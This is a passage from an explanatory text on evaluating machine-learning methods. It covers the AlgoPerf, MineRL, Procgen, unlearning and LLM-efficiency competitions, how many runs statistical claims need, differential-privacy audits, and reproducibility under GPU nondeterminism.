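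The organisers therefore designed three variants of each task, for example by changing the activation function (the rule by which each unit turns its input into an output). They drew the variants for the final test at random after submissions closed. Participants knew the possible variants but not which would be drawn. This is a mild test of whether a method transfers, because the data and the goal stay the same.

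### The first AlgoPerf competition

*Accelerating Neural Network Training* reports the results of the first competition, which drew 18 submissions from ten teams. Under the external rule, the organisers tried five settings on each task instead of the 20 originally planned, and repeated the procedure with five seeds. Self-tuning programs got one run per seed and three times as long to finish it. The competition still took about 49,240 hours on the eight-chip machines, or almost 400,000 chip-hours.

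Distributed Shampoo won under the external rule and was about 28% faster on average than the baseline, a well-tuned variant of AdamW. Shampoo accounts for relationships between weights, whereas the AdamW family scales each weight's step separately. Shampoo was the fastest on only two of the eight tasks, but won because it did reasonably well on most of them.

Schedule-Free AdamW, which doesn't need a schedule for reducing its step size, won under the self-tuning rule. It was about 8% faster than the baseline and the only self-tuning entry to beat it. It would have come eighth under the external rule. No submission under either rule reached the target on every task.

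The held-out variants had little effect on the ranking. When the organisers recalculated the external results without them, only two programs swapped places. The variants cancelled seven of the external entrants' results on the original tasks but, according to the published times, only one of these was an outright failure to train. In the other six, the program reached the variant's target within the time limit but took more than four times as long as the fastest entry.

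Five of those six were on the molecule task, where a program called CASPR Adaptive needed only 12% of the allowed time on the variant. As a result, every program that needed more than 48%, including the baseline, lost its points for the original task. When a time limit depends on the fastest competitor, one unusually fast entry can change everyone's results.

The organisers concluded that the variants probably weren't worth using and recommended replacing them with one or two additional tasks. They acknowledged that the threat of held-out variants may have discouraged participants from tailoring their programs to the known tasks. The results can't show how large this effect was, because every participant faced the same threat.

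### Scoring a run that times out

AlgoPerf treats a run that misses its target as if it had taken infinitely long, which is harsh on near misses. On one image task, Distributed Shampoo and the baseline each reached the target with only one or two of five seeds, and their remaining runs fell just short. Neither got any points for the task.

The obvious alternative is to assume that the program would have finished just after the deadline, but this is much too generous to programs that would never have finished. Suppose a program takes half as long as the baseline on four tasks and fails on the other four, where the baseline uses 90% of the allowed time. If each failure counts as 100% of the allowed time, the program's average time (as a geometric mean) is

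√(0.5 × 1/0.9) ≈ 0.75

times the baseline's. It would appear to be 25% faster although it failed half the tasks.

Similarly, in the competition, CASPR Adaptive earned points on only four of the eight tasks but came third when the organisers averaged speed-ups this way.

When failed runs are assigned an infinite time, the median over seeds is easier to work with than the average. With five seeds, one failure makes the average infinite, but the median stays finite as long as at least three runs succeed. The evaluator should also report the number of timeouts, because a method that usually works but sometimes doesn't finish has a different problem from one that is always slow.

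If the evaluator compares models at a deadline, the rules can require the program to save its work regularly so that the evaluator can score the last saved model. This suits methods that improve a model gradually. It can mislead when a method works in stages, because a half-finished safety intervention may leave the model worse than it was at the start. The rules therefore have to specify whether the saved model counts or the run has failed. The submitter should not lose points for delays caused by the evaluator's equipment.

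### The 2026 round

*Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) presents the newest round of AlgoPerf, with 13 self-tuning entries. The organisers moved to four Nvidia A100 chips, added a language-modelling task and scored programs only on the nine known tasks. They also cut the time limit for self-tuning programs from three times the standard time to 1.5 times.

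Kasimbeg and colleagues published the official ranking and also recalculated it, first by counting training steps instead of seconds, and then with targets that were 10% easier. The table below mentions PyTorch and JAX, two software systems for building neural networks.

| Entry | Official rank | Rank by steps | Rank by time with easier targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule-Free AdamW v2 (PyTorch) | 1 | 1 | 3 |
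| AdEMAMix with a very long warm-up (PyTorch) | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| Schedule-Free AdamW v2 (JAX) | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| Muon (PyTorch) | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Muon (JAX) | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| AdEMAMix (PyTorch) | 12 | 11 | 2 |
| Single-worker DiLoCo (JAX) | 13 | 13 | 13 |

Changing the unit moved no entry by more than one place. But this comparison probably understates the difference, because the organisers had already stopped the slowest programs at the time limit, so a program that would have reached the target in few but slow steps has no step count to compare.

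Relaxing the targets had a much larger effect. AdEMAMix rose from twelfth to second because it could now reach seven targets instead of three. A method can therefore do poorly at one threshold and very well at another that many users would accept. But the targets were not all relaxed by the same amount. On an ad-click prediction task, one standard program reached the new target in 5% of the time it had needed for the old one, compared with about 75% on the language task.

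The length of the run can also affect which algorithm does best. Kasimbeg and colleagues cite a comparison on language models in which Muon did best in short runs, but two other algorithms overtook it in longer ones.

The results also show how much wall-clock time depends on engineering. Two versions of Schedule-Free AdamW v2 came first and fifth, a gap that Kasimbeg and colleagues attribute to differences in speed between PyTorch and JAX. In the PyTorch version of Muon, with the same settings, splitting the heaviest calculation across the chips instead of repeating it on each one raised the score from 0.38 to 0.42. Such improvements help anyone running the code, but a researcher judging the underlying idea should also look at the number of steps.

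The second-place entry used AdEMAMix, which adds a long-term memory of past gradients to AdamW and phases it in gradually. This entry phased it in over 500,000 steps, but the tasks have planned lengths of only 8,000 to 113,000 steps, so the memory was hardly used. Its high score is therefore evidence for well-tuned AdamW. The entry that did use the long-term memory came twelfth.

### MineRL and Procgen

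In the MineRL contests, the program controls a Minecraft character and has to obtain a diamond, which requires a long series of steps such as collecting wood and making tools. It earns points for each step. The organisers limited both samples and time, and the two limits constrained different methods.

In the first round of the 2019 MineRL contest, teams trained their own programs and submitted the finished models. In the second, the organisers trained up to five submissions per team from random weights. Each run could use 8 million frames (single images of the game), or about 110 hours of play, and 144 hours (six days) of computing on specified cloud machines. A program could skip frames to save time, but skipped frames still counted towards the frame limit. The original plan, *The MineRL 2019 Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning using Human Priors* (Guss, Codel and Hofmann,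 2019), had allowed only four days of training.

The sample limit did not restrict every team, because teams could also learn from a large collection of recorded human play that did not count towards the 8 million frames. The second-place team, mc_rl, trained its program entirely on these recordings and used no samples from the game. The only effective limits on such a method are computing time and the size of the collection.

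The organisers also changed the game's appearance and actions for the second round. *Guaranteeing Reproducibility in Deep Learning Competitions* (2020) presents retraining as a way to stop participants from using their knowledge of Minecraft to write rules by hand. But Guss, Milani and colleagues report that teams in 2019 still used small hand-designed routines, which broke when the game changed.

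For the 2020 contest, the organisers therefore encoded the actions and the character's inventory as strings of 64 numbers with no stated meaning. Participants could no longer write a rule such as "if you have wood, make planks", because nothing in the data identified wood or planks. Training could use at most 8 million frames and four days on a single Nvidia P100 chip, and the organisers again ran the submitted training code themselves in the second round.

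| Team (2020) | Score of submitted model, round 1 | Score after organisers' training, round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| HelloWorld | 19.84 | 39.55 |
| NoActionWasted | 16.48 | 12.79 |
| michal_opanowicz | 9.29 | 13.29 |
| cit-ec.de | 6.40 | 72.51 |

The winner, cit-ec.de, had been fifth in the first round, so an evaluator who stopped after that round would have given the prize to a different team. Part of the change in rank may come from improvements that teams made between the rounds, so these scores don't show how the same program performs before and after retraining.

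Procgen, a 2020 contest based on simple video games with computer-generated levels, used the same approach on a larger scale. According to *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021), the organisers trained and tested thousands of submitted programs. They limited the number of samples and judged how efficiently each program learned separately from how well it coped with new conditions.

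MineRL's time limit also determined how soon the organisers could announce a winner. In 2019, 13 teams qualified for the second round. With five submissions each and six days per run, the final training could take up to 390 machine-days. The organisers could train different submissions at the same time, but they could not speed up a single run with faster or additional chips, because that would have changed the limit. After they extended the submission deadline, the long runs delayed the final results.

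## How many runs a verdict needs

Each run takes time and money, so an evaluator should work out how many a claim requires before starting. Ten runs are usually enough to expose a method that fails often, but not to show that a method rarely fails. One audit of a privacy guarantee used more than 200,000 runs.

### Failure rates

Suppose an evaluator runs a method n times and it succeeds every time. If the method fails with probability q, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − q)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of q that makes this chance 5%, which is

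1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The table also gives the bound after a single failure, which takes a slightly longer calculation.

| Runs | Upper bound after no failures | Upper bound after one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 39% |
| 20 | 14% | 22% |
| 59 | 5% | 8% |
| 299 | 1% | 1.6% |

Ten successes out of ten are compatible with a method that fails a quarter of the time. To rule out failure rates above 5% with 95% confidence, a laboratory needs 59 successes in a row, and for 1% it needs 299. After n successes in a row, where n is at least 20, the highest failure rate that can't be ruled out is about 3/n.

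It takes fewer runs to expose an unreliable method. If a method fails in one run out of five, ten runs have an 89% chance of including at least one failure.

The bound applies only to runs like the ones the evaluator made. If 59 runs with different seeds all succeed on one base model, they bound the failure rate for that model, but the method could still fail every time on another.

### Average scores

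For an average score, the evaluator has to decide how to divide the runs between inputs and seeds. Let σ(input) be the standard deviation of a method's typical score from one input to another, and σ(seed) the standard deviation between runs on the same input. With m inputs and k seeds for each, the variance of the average is

σ²(input)/m + σ²(seed)/(mk).

The standard error, which is the typical distance between the measured average and the true one, is the square root of this variance. Suppose σ(input) is 6 points, σ(seed) is 3 points, and the budget allows 20 runs.

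| Inputs | Seeds per input | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 1.5 points |
| 10 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 4 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 20 | 6.0 |

Twenty inputs with one seed each give the most precise average. With only five inputs, even an unlimited number of seeds would leave a standard error of 2.7, because extra seeds reduce only the second term.

In practice, a new input often costs more than another run, since someone has to write a task or collect data. If preparing an input costs as much as c runs, the cheapest design uses about

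(σ(seed)/σ(input)) × √c

seeds per input. In this example, two seeds per input become better than one once preparing an input costs more than eight runs. A few repeated seeds are also useful for another reason. With one seed per input, the evaluator can't tell whether a bad score came from the input or from bad luck.

The formula treats the inputs as a random sample from the range the claim covers. If the claim is only about the five inputs tested, the first term disappears and the standard error for 20 runs is 0.7 points. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (Knopov and Shvai, 2026) makes a similar distinction for test questions. A larger test set reduces the error from the choice of questions but not the variation between seeds. No number of runs on one benchmark can show whether a result would hold on another, so the evaluator needs several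 benchmarks to test that.

### Differences between methods

To compare two methods, an evaluator needs enough runs to distinguish a real difference from luck. For a true difference of d points, the usual formula gives about

15.7 × σ²/d²

runs of each method, where σ is the standard deviation between runs. This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of reporting one when none exists. Halving the difference quadruples the number of runs.

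*What Broke & Why* (2026) calculates that, in reinforcement-learning post-training, detecting a gain of five points takes 16 seeds per method and detecting a gain of two takes about a hundred. These numbers correspond to a σ of about 5 points. Many published gains are around two points, and almost nobody runs a hundred seeds. The σ in the formula has to come from separate training runs, because the variation in a model's score between checkpoints of one run doesn't show how far apart two runs would end.

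The evaluator can estimate σ by running one method several times and changing only the seed, as in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, but a small pilot gives a poor estimate. If scores follow a bell curve, the true σ could be up to 2.4 times the estimate from five runs (at 95% confidence), and the number of runs needed grows with the square of σ. Knopov and Shvai found in simulations that evaluators end up with too few runs less often if they plan with an upper bound on the variance instead of the pilot's estimate.

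Running both methods on the same inputs also helps, because the evaluator can then subtract the scores input by input and cancel out differences in difficulty. Sellam and colleagues did this when they compared each treated BERT model with the untreated model it came from.

Showing that two methods are equally good requires a different test. A developer might want to claim, for example, that a safety method doesn't make a model less useful. Finding no significant difference in two or three runs is weak support for this, because most differences wouldn't be detectable with so few runs. The evaluator should instead choose a margin too small to matter and check that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies inside it.

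Knopov and Shvai applied this test to Knopov's earlier comparison of two ways to train image models, which used two runs of each. The score was the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen unfamiliar image as stranger than a familiar one. The two methods' scores differed by less than 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the test did not confirm that they were within 0.01 of each other. With so few runs, it had only about a 3% chance of doing so. Even if the methods were identical, an 80% chance would have required 12 runs of each.

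### What differential privacy promises

Privacy guarantees can require many more runs, because they concern the probabilities of outcomes that may be rare. Let M be a training algorithm with some randomness in it. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every two datasets x and x′ that differ by one person's data and every set R of possible outcomes,

Pr[M(x) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ R] + δ.

The outcome here is the trained model. If ε is small, the algorithm is almost equally likely to produce any given model with or without that person's data, so an observer can learn little about whether it was used. For ε = 0.21, e^ε is about 1.23, so including the person's data can make an outcome at most 23% more likely, apart from rare exceptions allowed by the small number δ. Because the definition compares probabilities over possible runs, a single finished model can neither satisfy nor violate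 it.

The developer of a private algorithm normally supplies a mathematical proof that ε is at most some value. An auditor can test the claim by training many models with one extra example and many without it, then guessing from each model whether it had the example. Let TPR be the share of models with the example that the auditor identifies correctly, and FPR the share of models without it that the auditor wrongly says had it. If the guarantee holds, then

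(TPR − δ)/FPR ≤ e^ε.

Good guessing therefore gives a lower bound on ε. If that bound is above the value the developer claims to have proved, the proof or the code has a mistake.

### A guarantee that failed its audit

*Debugging Differential Privacy* (Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues, 2022) audited a method called Backpropagation Clipping. Its developers had published code that trained a network to read handwritten digits with 98.9% accuracy, and they claimed a privacy guarantee of ε = 0.21 and δ = 0.00001, which was 30 times better than the state of the art.

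The auditors trained 100,000 models on the usual 60,000 images and another 100,000 on the same images plus one. The extra image was a digit with a false label and a checkerboard pattern in the corner, which made its influence easier to detect. For each model, they measured the loss on this image and guessed that the model had trained on it if the loss was below 2.64.

The guess was "yes" for 4,922 of the models that had seen the image and for 174 of those that had not. Some of this difference could be luck, so the auditors calculated confidence bounds. The true positive rate was almost certainly at least 4,491 per 100,000 and the false positive rate at most 274 per 100,000. This gives

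(0.04491 − 0.00001)/0.00274 ≈ 16.4,

and since ln 16.4 is about 2.8, ε must be above 2.79. The probability of getting such bounds by chance was less than one in ten billion. Had the guarantee held, a false positive rate of 274 per 100,000 would have allowed a true positive rate of at most 339.

The cause was a coding error. Private training limits how much each example can change the weights and adds random noise in proportion to this limit. The program divided each example's contribution by the batch size, 4,096, before applying the limit. The noise calculation assumed the opposite order and also divided by the batch size, so the noise was 4,096 times too small. With the correct amount of noise, the model was significantly less accurate.

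Tramèr and colleagues call the number of models they trained absurd. They used that many to show that the true ε was at least ten times the claimed one. Refuting the claim with 99% confidence would have taken only 1,000 models, or about eight hours on one chip. That count excludes the 26,000 models they had already trained to choose the extra image from 25 candidates and the 2,000 they had trained to choose the threshold of 2.64. They discarded all of these and trained new ones for the test, because an auditor who picks the best threshold on a set of models and reports its success on the same set will overstate the leak.

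A thousand models were enough because the violation was so large. The number of runs also limits how large an ε an audit can demonstrate, even if the auditor never guesses wrong. If the auditor makes no errors on n models of each type, the upper bound on each error rate is about 3.7/n, with 95% confidence in both bounds together. The highest ε the audit can then demonstrate is 3.3 with 100 models of each type, 5.6 with 1,000 and 10.2 with 100,000. Sarmasarkar and colleagues reached this limit in audits with 200,000 test models, where the ε they could demonstrate stopped rising at about 10.2.

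If the guesses had been no better than chance, that would not have confirmed the guarantee, because a different extra image or a better way of guessing might still have revealed a leak. The same is true of audits of unlearning.

### A formal definition of unlearning

The formal definition of unlearning has the same structure, with a retrained model as the standard of comparison. Let A be the training algorithm, D the full dataset and F the part that the owner has to forget. The unlearning algorithm U receives the trained model A(D) and returns an altered one. U is (ε, δ)-unlearning if, for every set R of possible models,

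Pr[A(D without F) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε × Pr[U(A(D), F, D) ∈ R] + δ,

and if the same holds with the two probabilities exchanged. Retraining from scratch without F satisfies this with ε = 0 and δ = 0.

*Are we making progress in unlearning?* (Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) used this definition to judge a public competition. Its version fixes the dataset and the part to forget, so a good result applies to only one deletion request. Sarmasarkar and colleagues use a stricter version in which the guarantee must hold for every possible request.

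To estimate ε, the evaluator trains many unlearned and many retrained models and tries to tell them apart. A false positive is an unlearned model that the evaluator takes for a retrained one, and a false negative is the reverse. With FPR and FNR as the rates of these errors, the estimate is the larger of

ln((1 − δ − FPR)/FNR) and ln((1 − δ − FNR)/FPR).

Suppose FPR is 10%, FNR is 30% and δ is small enough to ignore. The two values are ln(0.9/0.3) ≈ 1.10 and ln(0.7/0.1) ≈ 1.95, so the estimate is the larger, 1.95. If the evaluator guesses by tossing a coin, both error rates are 50% and the estimate is 0.

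### The 2023 unlearning competition

The competition ran from September to November 2023 as part of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and drew 1,121 teams. The organisers had trained a network to estimate people's ages from photographs of their faces. In the competition's scenario, some of those people, whose photographs made up about 2% of the training data, then asked for them to be deleted. Teams had to write a program that removed the influence of those photographs without making the network much worse at estimating ages.

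Teams submitted code and never saw the photographs, the trained network or the tests that would distinguish unlearned models from retrained ones. The organisers ran each program 512 times with a total limit of eight hours, or 56 seconds per run. They set the limit at about 20% of the time retraining would take, since a slower method would have little advantage over retraining. For the final ranking, they ran the programs again on a new random choice of people to forget.

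For each photograph in the forget set, the organisers compared how confident 512 unlearned models and 512 retrained models were in the correct age group. They tried many rules for telling the two sets of models apart and kept the one that gave the highest ε. Each increase of 0.5 in ε halved the points for that photograph. They then averaged the points and reduced the result if the unlearned models were less accurate than the retrained ones.

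These estimates are good enough for a ranking, but they are not lower bounds like the one in the audit of Backpropagation Clipping, because they don't account for chance. The organisers also chose each rule using the same models on which they measured its errors. When Triantafillou and colleagues later measured the errors on fresh models, the methods looked slightly better at forgetting and their order stayed the same.

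The larger problem was that all 512 runs of a program started from the same trained network. The definition compares what happens over many possible trainings, and the contest sampled only one. In a later analysis with many starting networks, most methods got similar scores, but the contest's set-up had underrated the entry from the team Fanchuan. Most of the other leading methods added noise to the weights or reset some of them at random. Fanchuan's did neither, so it was nearly deterministic, and its models varied much less than the retrained ones, which made the two groups easy to tell apart. More runs from the same network would not have solved this.

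Triantafillou and colleagues analysed seven of the top eight entries (they could not reproduce the other) and found that several forgot better than five established methods. The comparison favours the entries because teams had developed them to do well on this score, so the researchers also used it to tune the established methods.

They also tested the methods on a second dataset of handwritten letters and digits from many writers. They trimmed it to the same size as the photograph collection to give the old settings the best chance of working. Each method ran once with its old settings and once after light tuning, with three possible values for each of three settings.

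On the new task, only some of the top entries still beat the established methods. Sebastian, which resets 99% of the weights and retrains the network, was by far the best with its old settings. The researchers found no settings that worked well for Fanchuan's method in their small search. They had to remove a correction from another entry because it was written for exactly ten age groups and the new task had 62 categories. They caution that more tuning could change the ranking. Two datasets can show that a method depends on its settings, but they are too few to estimate how much its score varies between datasets or to predict how it will do on a third.

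### Reusing trained models

Unlearning is supposed to avoid retraining, so retraining hundreds of models to check every deletion makes little sense. Triantafillou and colleagues suggest evaluating a method thoroughly once and relying on that result for many later uses. This is reasonable only if good evidence shows that the method works equally well on new requests, so they consider transfer to a second dataset important.

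They also compared ways to evaluate that take less compute. In the most careful design, they calculated each method's forgetting score 20 times to measure its uncertainty, each time using 1,024 new original models, 1,024 unlearned models and 1,024 retrained models.

| Design | Models trained from scratch | Runs of the unlearning method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New models every time | 40,960 | 20,480 | The standard for comparison |
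| Bootstrapping from 8,192 of each | 16,384 | 8,192 | A good approximation |
| The same 1,024 originals and 1,024 retrained models every time | 2,048 | 20,480 | Similar scores and the same ranking |
| One original and 1,024 retrained models | 1,025 | 20,480 | Underrates Fanchuan's method |

Bootstrapping means drawing random samples, with repeats allowed, from a fixed pool of models. Reusing the same 1,024 original models saves more computation, because training from scratch takes the most. The original and retrained models don't depend on the unlearning method, so an evaluator comparing ten methods can train these models once and use them for all ten.

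Researchers often use a simpler measure, the gap between the unlearned and retrained models' accuracy on the deleted data. It did not work as a substitute in this study, because methods with similar accuracy gaps had very different forgetting scores.

### Audits with one or two training runs

Another way to save runs is to get more information from each. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, test many examples at once. The auditor tosses a coin for each example to decide whether to include it, trains one model and then guesses the results of the tosses. The auditor may skip examples that are hard to judge. If the algorithm is private with δ = 0, each guess is correct with a probability of at most

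e^ε/(e^ε + 1),

which is 73% for ε = 1. If the auditor gets 800 out of 1,000 guesses right, their formula gives a lower bound on ε of about 1.16 with 95% confidence. On an image classifier with a proved limit of ε = 4, the audit demonstrated that ε was at least 1.8. That would expose a false claim of ε = 1, but it leaves open whether the true value was 2 or 4.

Better guessing cannot always close this gap. Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett (2026), in *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?*, illustrate the reasons with three simple algorithms, none of which is private for any finite ε:

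- One algorithm publishes the record of a single randomly chosen person. The auditor learns that person's record but has to guess about everyone else, so with many guesses the success rate is close to 50%.
- Another publishes the whole dataset with a small probability and otherwise publishes nothing. If the probability is 1%, the auditor's expected success rate is 50.5%. An evaluator would need 299 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the leak even once.
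- The last one combines everyone's data into a single yes-or-no result. Someone who knew all the other records could work out the missing one, but in a one-run audit all the records are uncertain at the same time.

Trained networks have a version of the last problem, because every example affects the same weights. The older, multi-run audits get arbitrarily close to the true ε for any algorithm, given enough runs and the right pair of datasets. Keinan and colleagues show that one-run audits can do this only for some algorithms.

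An auditor who can watch the training needs fewer runs. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) reduced the number from thousands to two by observing every update to the weights and using the fact that the standard private training method adds noise that follows a bell curve. An auditor who knows the curve's shape can estimate its centre and width from common outcomes, then calculate how likely rare ones are without seeing them. The method found coding errors that earlier audits had missed. However, few outside auditors can observe every update.

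### Stopping early

The right number of runs depends on how large the leak is, which the auditor doesn't know in advance. Auditors therefore tend to choose a very large number. Kutta, Dunsche and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Auditing for f-Differential Privacy*, estimate that this number is often a hundred times larger than necessary. They propose checking the evidence as it arrives and stopping once it is strong enough.

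An evaluator who keeps adding seeds until method X significantly beats method Y needs a test designed for repeated checking, because an ordinary test will produce too many false positives. Kutta and colleagues simulated data with no effect and applied an ordinary test with a 5% error rate after every new data point. By 200 data points, the test had found an effect in about 24% of the simulations, and the share would approach 100% if the testing never stopped.

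A proper sequential test raises the standard of evidence to allow for the repeated checks, so it can stop after a few runs if the leak is large and continue if the leak is small. In *Sequentially Auditing Differential Privacy*, González (2025) used such a test to detect violations in a private training algorithm before a single training run had finished.

### Auditing unlearning algorithms in 2026

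Sarmasarkar and colleagues adapted the one-run idea to unlearning, but combined several runs because each one reveals less. For methods without guarantees, they used 50 calibration rounds to learn how models behave when they have and haven't seen each batch of data, then ten test runs. Ten runs of the usual two-dataset comparison could not have demonstrated any leak, even if every guess had been correct.

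One of the audited methods has a guarantee that holds only if the loss has a simple bowl shape, which a neural network's loss does not. On images, the audit gave a lower bound of 142.5 for this method's ε, higher than for any method without a guarantee. The bound was only 10 when the data to forget came largely from different categories than the rest, and about 4 on text by Shakespeare. An audit that used only one choice of data could therefore have made the method look far better than it was.

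The audit also shows that a low lower bound can be weak evidence of forgetting. For one method with a valid guarantee, the researchers loosened the guarantee in steps until ε was 100,000, which permits practically any leak. The lower bound stayed near zero throughout. Either the method forgets far better than its guarantee requires or the audit is too weak to detect the leaks, and more runs of the same audit may not show which is true.

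### Checking the code instead

An auditor who has the source code may not need to train any models. Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, run a privacy program twice, on two datasets that differ by one record. They record the random numbers and the noisy results from the first run and reuse them in the second, so any remaining difference must come from the extra record. The auditor then checks that this difference appears only where the program is supposed to handle private data, and that it is no larger than the program assumes when it calculates the noise.

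Cebere and colleagues tested 12 open-source libraries and found 13 violations. One library limited extreme values in the data but then calculated its result from the original data. An unusual record could therefore have a much larger effect than the noise could hide. The check takes about the same resources as an ordinary software test, so developers can repeat it after every change.

Such a check could also have found the error in Backpropagation Clipping. Tramèr and colleagues note that the total gradient of a batch can never exceed the batch size times the limit for one example. The published code violated this rule, and an auditor could have discovered the violation by measuring a gradient, without training 200,000 models.

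A code check requires the auditor to control the program's random numbers, which is difficult when the program runs on many machines at once. A program that passes may still leak data in code that the test didn't reach, or for records unlike the ones the auditor tried.

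## Reproducing a run and checking one that cannot be repeated

An evaluator who reruns a submitted program has to decide whether the result agrees with the submitter's. Agreement can mean three different things.

| Standard | What has to match | What a match shows |
|---|---|---|
| Identical weights | Every number in the finished model | This program, run on these inputs, returns this model |
| Same score | The two scores, within the usual variation between runs | The submitter's score was not a fluke or a mistake |
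| Same conclusion | The finding, when the evaluator uses held-out inputs | The method works on more than the inputs its author used |

Identical weights are the hardest to get, but they are weak evidence that a method works, because a method that works with only one seed can still reproduce its model exactly with that seed. They matter for establishing which computation someone carried out, for example in a dispute over whether a company trained a model the way it promised. Matching scores are enough for most contests. A laboratory choosing a method for its next model needs the conclusion to hold on new inputs.

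### Why two runs of the same program differ

Fixing the seed doesn't guarantee identical weights. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order of additions can change a sum. *DASH* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in the common 32-bit format. Adding 10⁸ + 10⁻⁶ − 10⁸ from left to right gives 0, because rounding removes the small number when the computer adds it to the large one. The order 10⁸ − 10⁸ + 10⁻⁶ gives the correct answer, 10⁻⁶.

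A graphics chip (GPU) splits a long sum among many small processors. In its fastest mode, it adds each part as soon as it is ready, so the order changes from run to run, which can slightly change the total. Qiang and colleagues repeated one gradient calculation ten times for attention, the part of a language model that relates words to one another. The largest deviation averaged between 0.0002 and 0.0005, depending on the type of attention. These differences are tiny, but they can accumulate because each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced.

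Changing the hardware also changes the order of operations. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, explain that GPU types differ in the number of processors and the size and speed of their memory, so they divide the same calculation differently. Repeated runs on one type of GPU gave identical results, but runs on three types produced three different models, even with the same software, seed and deterministic settings.

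The number of GPUs can also change a model's output, as *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) shows for models too large for one chip. This affects training as well as use, because in reinforcement learning a language model learns from text it generated itself. One program usually generates the text and another does the training, and the two can assign noticeably different probabilities to the same words.

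### What it costs to remove the differences

On one type of GPU, the remedy is to add the numbers in a fixed order. Qiang and colleagues report that this slows the gradient calculation for attention by up to 37.9% in a widely used program, because processors have to wait for one another. Their better schedule makes the fixed-order calculation up to 1.28 times as fast. Even if that gain applied in the worst case, the calculation would still be about 20% slower than without a fixed order. But attention is only part of training, and most other parts can be made repeatable with little slowdown. Qiang and colleagues write that companies increasingly treat deterministic training as standard practice.

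Making text generation reproducible has caused a greater loss of speed. A server processes several requests at once, and the number of requests affects the order in which it adds numbers. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that the company Thinking Machines Lab removed this dependence in 2025 and got identical output from a model with 8 billion weights in 1,000 repeated runs, but generation speed fell by about 61.5%. Another team reduced the loss to about 34% and extended the approach to fully reproducible reinforcement learning.

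Srivastava and colleagues found a way to get identical weights on different types of GPU. The submitter calculates in 64 bits and rounds to 32 after each layer, which usually removes the differences between chips. Sometimes a value is so close to the midpoint between two 32-bit numbers that one chip rounds it up and the other rounds it down. The submitter therefore records the direction of rounding, and the evaluator copies it in those borderline cases. On average, the evaluator had to correct only 20 to 25 values per training step.

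This method made training take 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the submitter and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the evaluator. The largest model in the experiments had 117 million weights, and the researchers left training across several machines to future work.

Exact reproduction makes it easy to settle a dispute about a training run. Both sides save a hash of the weights at regular intervals, then compare the hashes from halfway through the run. The result shows which half contains the first difference, and they repeat the comparison at the midpoint of that half. With 1,024 intervals, ten comparisons identify the one where the runs diverge. A judge can then repeat only that interval to see who is right, without trusting either side.

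### What a submission has to pin

A submitter who wants an evaluator to obtain identical weights has to fix and hand over:

- the code and the exact command that starts it
- the version of every library and of the GPU's own software
- the base model and the data, with a hash for each file
- every seed, and the order in which the program uses the data
- all settings, including the batch size and the schedule for the step size
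- the number format, the type and number of chips, and the way the program divides the model among them
- the switches that make each library's calculations deterministic.

If the evaluator only has to match a score, the exact chips and switches matter less. The submitter should then also state how much the score varies between seeds, so the evaluator can judge a shortfall.

An evaluator who wants to restart a run in the middle needs more than the weights at that point. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) lists what else a checkpoint must contain: the running averages of past gradients, the state of the random number generator, the position in the step-size schedule, the step counters and the position in the data. Without these, the restarted run diverges from the original, even though the weights it starts from look correct. Xia and colleagues used all of them to repeat 2,100 fine-tuning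 steps exactly on models with 7 to 14 billion weights.

### What organisers found when they reran entries

In the 2023 LLM Efficiency Challenge, contestants had 24 hours on one GPU to fine-tune an open language model. *NeurIPS 2023 LLM Efficiency Fine-tuning Competition* (Saroufim, Perlitz et al., 2025) reports that 182 teams registered and made 225 submissions. In the first round, teams handed in their weights and the code for running the model. The ten best teams in each of two hardware categories then had to share their complete training code, and one of the organisers ran it to check the results and look for cheating.

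More than half of the entries failed before they could run. Each team had submitted a recipe for building its container, and many recipes listed a library without its version. Those recipes stopped working when two popular libraries changed. Other recipes relied on files that existed only on the contestant's computer, or took so long to build that the process timed out. The organisers put a great deal of work into repairs, and concluded in their slides for the NeurIPS conference that "Docker and pip are not that reproducible of a combo" (these are the standard tools for building containers and installing Python libraries). Teams can avoid most of these failures by submitting the finished container instead of the recipe.

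The reruns themselves went better. All the leading entries that the organisers reproduced finished fine-tuning within the time limit, most in 15 to 20 hours. At the rental prices Saroufim and colleagues quote, 20 hours cost about $7 on the cheaper GPU and $20 on the more expensive one, much less than the cost of the labour to repair a broken entry.

Results from reproducible training did not necessarily carry over to new tasks. The organisers scored the models on both announced and secret tasks. Across entries, the correlation between the two scores was only 0.18 in one hardware category and −0.08 in the other. Some models that did well on the announced tasks scored near chance on some of the secret ones. Saroufim and colleagues suggest that contestants had fitted their models too closely to the announced tasks, or that the two sets of tasks measured different skills.

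Triantafillou and colleagues left the fifth-place entry out of their analysis of the 2023 unlearning competition because they could not reproduce it. The program had run well enough during the contest to earn that place. They mention the failure in a footnote but give no reason for it, so readers can't tell whether the method was unreliable or something in its software or settings had changed.

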